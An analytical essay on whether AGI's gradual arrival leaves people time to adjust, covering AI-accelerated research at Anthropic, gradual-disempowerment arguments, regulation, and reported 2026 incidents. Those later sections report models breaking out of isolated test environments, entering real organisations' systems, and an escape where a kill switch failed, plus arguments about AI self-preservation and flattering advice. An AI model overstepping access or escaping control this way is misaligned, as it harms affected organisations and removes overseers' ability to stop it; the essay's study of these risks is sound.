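The return to trend with Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks, because Opus 4.7 was probably a much smaller model and Mythos Preview had little time to help build it. Later ECI scores are better evidence. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend predicted 164.5. The record was still within the expected range, so the April jump had not led to visibly runaway progress among released models.

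Companies' unreleased models may be more advanced than their released ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts from December 2026 include three unreleased models, and that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic's engineers added to its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

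Anthropic also gives each new model the same research exercise, speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Choosing what to work on is harder. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model the previous November, 51% of the time. But when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

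Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems, because great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI can speed up research a good deal without having such an idea. But people still limit the pace. As Claude produced more code, human review of it became a bottleneck.

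In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Outside estimates of the overall effect were modest at first. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the real gain at about 1.6 times. Research also needs compute, so by Todd's account that gain would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

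By November, METR had a much higher estimate. After more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, its staff concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the factor was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The factor fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

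Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raised this figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

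The blogger nostalgebraist read the same acceleration differently, pointing out in a post after METR's report (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's models had shown a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when AI could do little to help with research. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, so Anthropic may have been late in getting the full benefit of reasoning models. This would explain why the speed-up is smaller across all developers than at Anthropic alone.

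Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to that speedup, AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below half. The extra compute would still be partly a result of AI, but Anthropic would have to keep buying chips to sustain the pace.

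Kaplan's article makes the feedback loop somewhat more plausible. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan thought public estimates had usually been too high. If better algorithms matter more than bigger training runs, AI that finds better algorithms is working on the main source of progress. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so this doesn't remove the bottleneck.

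Some algorithms also help large models much more than small ones, which makes them harder to find in small experiments. Davidson (2026) concluded in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case for an explosion, but probably only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further.

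The public record so far looks continuous apart from the break in 2024, and Simon could fairly cite it as support. Work inside Anthropic shows early signs of a process that could end this continuity. If the pace of that work settles at twice the old rate, progress will still come in steps, but faster. If the pace keeps rising as each model helps to build the next, the intelligence explosion Good described will have begun. One year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

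## Whether a gradual arrival gives people time to adjust

Simon thought a gradual arrival could be safe. In the 2019 article, he wrote that self-awareness would emerge slowly enough for the people around a computer to "have time to adapt". He thought machines would inevitably become the dominant intelligence on the planet, but he argued that people would control the early stages and could use that control to choose a peaceful route.

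### Why Simon expects a peaceful transition

Simon described four scenarios. They can overlap, and all of them end with machines in the dominant position.

| Scenario | What happens | Why Simon doesn't expect a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful coexistence | People rely on machines' advice more and more, until machines manage most of society | Machines don't compete with people for food, mates or status |
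| Mad machine | A machine turns on its makers | Developers have no reason to build in a survival instinct, and other machines would eliminate a dangerous one |
| Mad man | An owner uses AGI to gain power or wealth | Machines obey their owners unquestioningly only for the first few generations |
| Mad mankind | People rise up against the machines | Most people are too comfortable to rebel, and owners can restore machines from backups |

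His case for the peaceful scenario rests on how people would build and run the first machines. These would be few and huge, under "the watchful control of human minders". Society would hold the minders responsible for any harm, as it holds drivers responsible for accidents. Developers would also choose the machines' goals. A learning system repeats whatever moves it toward its goals, so Simon believed its behaviour would be "entirely the consequence of the goals". Developers would drop designs that were not pleasant, useful and safe. In the 2018 version for Digital Trends, he argued that they would do so because nobody could sell an unpleasant machine.

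Simon also saw no need to give a machine an instinct for self-preservation, because its contents would survive in backups whatever happened to the hardware, and a machine that resisted replacement would only hinder its developers.

A gradual arrival would help in some ways. Minders can watch a few machines more closely than millions, and developers can drop a bad design only if there is a next generation. But slowness doesn't ensure that developers can give a machine the goals they intend. Market pressure is also a poor guarantee, because buyers choose what pleases them, and a machine that flatters them may sell better than one that gives correct advice. Bostrom and others have argued that a machine could also develop a drive to preserve itself without anyone programming it, since it can rarely achieve its goal once it is switched off.

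Simon thought a malicious owner more dangerous than a rogue machine, because developers can set a machine's motives but not its owner's. He worried more about owners using AGI to sway opinion or manipulate markets than about armed robots. He expected this danger to pass within a few AGI generations, once machines judged requests by "their own common good" and refused destructive ones. But machines that refused their owners' orders would no longer be under the direct control that his peaceful scenario depends on.

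Simon's 2018 article assumes "appropriate safeguards" in every scenario, so safety is partly a premise of his argument. In August 2020 he wrote for INFORMS that people could set AGI's goals "at least initially". He opposed a ban on AGI development, which he thought would move the work to countries that ignored it, and favoured an open development process.

### Change that nobody notices

Simon's peaceful scenario describes how people would lose control. Executives already consult spreadsheets before making financial decisions, and he expected AGI to offer judgments and opinions as well. As its advice proved right more often than their own judgment, people would give it more weight, first in business and then in military planning. Computers would gain control over more and more of society, he wrote, "not by force but because we listen to their advice and follow it".

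Nobody in this account has much reason to object. The public probably doesn't know, the minders enjoy their prestige, and a president is unlikely to turn off the machine whose advice helped him win. Simon concluded that if the machines are patient, the human population "will not even notice". In 2020 he told AI Time Journal much the same about the emergence of AGI itself.

This undermines his inference, because people don't adjust to a change they haven't noticed. His comparison with the slow replacement of *Homo erectus* has the same problem. He noted that there is no evidence of deliberate extermination, but *Homo erectus* vanished despite the long overlap.

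Simon often seems to use "adapting" to mean getting used to a technology, which is weaker than steering it. He pointed out that people soon take running water, air-conditioning and cash machines for granted, and thought they would accept almost any technology within a few generations or even a few years. Getting used to a technology can make it harder to steer, because people stop asking whether they want it.

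People who did notice might not be able to act. Simon wrote that AGI would run on many servers in remote places, with safeguards designed to keep it going through any calamity. Without an off switch it could be very hard to stop, and he could "only hope" that developers would make one a priority. He also expected that resistance would have "only a minor impact" and that owners, backed by governments, would crush any revolt, as British authorities did when the Luddites attacked mechanical looms in 1812.

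A defender of Simon could reply that the public doesn't have to see the whole transition, because each step brings its own failures and developers can correct them before taking the next. Simon expected early machines to give some poor advice and early robots to cause well-publicised accidents. The reply is sound as long as failures show up while they are small and somebody can fix the cause in time.

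### How small steps can remove control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI can itself cause people to lose control, without any abrupt takeover. People influence the economy, culture and government partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems depend on them. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over their work, people lose that leverage even if every law stays the same.

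The losses can reinforce each other, since whoever holds economic power can use it to shape culture and politics. Yet each replacement may be a sensible decision for the company or ministry that makes it. Simon gave the fact that every step would seem like a good idea as a reason for calm, but here it is the source of the danger. The defence based on small failures doesn't help much either, because the employer doesn't see the replacement as a failure.

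*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines the mechanism Simon described in the case of a single user. A system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops questioning its answers, and those answers affect how quickly that happens. The harm a single answer can do will therefore change with use, even if a developer checked before launch that it was small.

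Competition could spread the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, considers teams of people and AI assistants that outperform people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. If such teams win business, more of the economy's important work will diverge from what people want, well before AI competes with people directly.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points, where such losses have gone too far, among their research priorities.

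In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that arguments of this kind leave out most of what societies do. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and resist, so a trend may branch or reverse. That also counts against Simon's dismissal of resistance. But Jedlička doesn't predict a smooth adjustment, and expects that the mere anticipation of superhuman AI could cause a social rupture, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. His evidence is mostly historical analogies, which show that people can avoid an unnoticed slide but not how likely they are to do so.

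### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, and published the cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Meta reported a case of its own in August, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

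OpenAI also made substantial changes to how it worked. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expected them to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

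A defender of Simon would hope for this kind of correction. The harm was limited, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. That fits Simon's view that a survival instinct needn't appear by itself. The models were recklessly pursuing the exercises they had been given, and they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

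Simon's confidence that developers choose a machine's goals looks less well supported. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of this biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It had also found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

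Anthropic's delay in finding a fourth incident is more worrying still. It discovered the incident in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, but the incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic had released the finished Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. Developers can't use small failures to guide the next step if they find them several steps later. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

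OpenAI's first round of corrections wasn't enough either. On September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused development for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. After this failure, which happened to be survivable, the off switch became a priority, as Simon had hoped. By late November, OpenAI was training models offline and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

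### Laws and oversight

Simon's comparison with drivers assumes that the law will make owners answer for their machines. California has had part of that law since January 2026, when it began requiring major AI companies to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks and follow them, Fortune (2026) reports. Unlike drivers, these companies write the rules they must follow. Compliance can also be disputed. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it launched a new coding model.

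The European Union has moved back some of the deadlines in its AI Act. The act requires human oversight, among other duties, for high-risk uses of AI, including some in hiring and credit. People might come to rely on a machine's advice in these decisions, as Simon predicted. In July 2026, *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

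The first postponement lasts 16 months. If the time horizon kept doubling at the rate METR has measured since 2023, it would double about 3.7 times in that period, becoming roughly thirteen times as long. This is only an illustration, since a longer time horizon doesn't make a hiring system proportionally more dangerous. The delay also leaves other parts of the Act in place, including a requirement that the leading laboratories adopt a safety policy. Still, the delay shows that legislators can have years of warning and not be ready.

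AI may also become harder to oversee during a gradual arrival. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this is happening with frontier models.

OpenAI itself proposed stricter rules in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require developers to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like this to become a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument required in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration.

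### Whether slow adoption leaves more time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have much more time than trends in AI's abilities suggest. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a new ability changes the economy only after companies build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work. Laws and social norms also have to catch up. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average annual growth of less than 3%, and it was important because that growth lasted so long.

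Like Simon, Narayanan and Kapoor expect no obvious moment when AGI arrives. They also draw a distinction he didn't, between what a system can do (capability) and what people allow it to do (power). A very capable system can remain a tool if people don't let it act without oversight. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep that oversight, with regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

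AI companies' experience gives this view some support. Even at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, and most businesses are less prepared to reorganise around AI. But Anthropic's example also shows how quickly a company can adopt AI when its work is already digital. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, whereas a company can add an AI model to software it already uses. AI can also help design the products and training needed for its own adoption, which past technologies couldn't do.

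The 2026 incidents are mixed evidence on how AI models gain power. Anthropic believes that cutting its test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI's models, however, broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. In both cases, the models acquired power during testing that nobody had decided to give them. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy offers no protection at that stage.

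OpenAI used to rely only on limits to what AI is allowed to do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Slow adoption would give people more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but disempowerment can also happen slowly, so the extra decades help only if people use them to protect their influence. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might have sudden effects even if most of the economy changes slowly. They recommend early warning systems for it, and METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was a step toward one.
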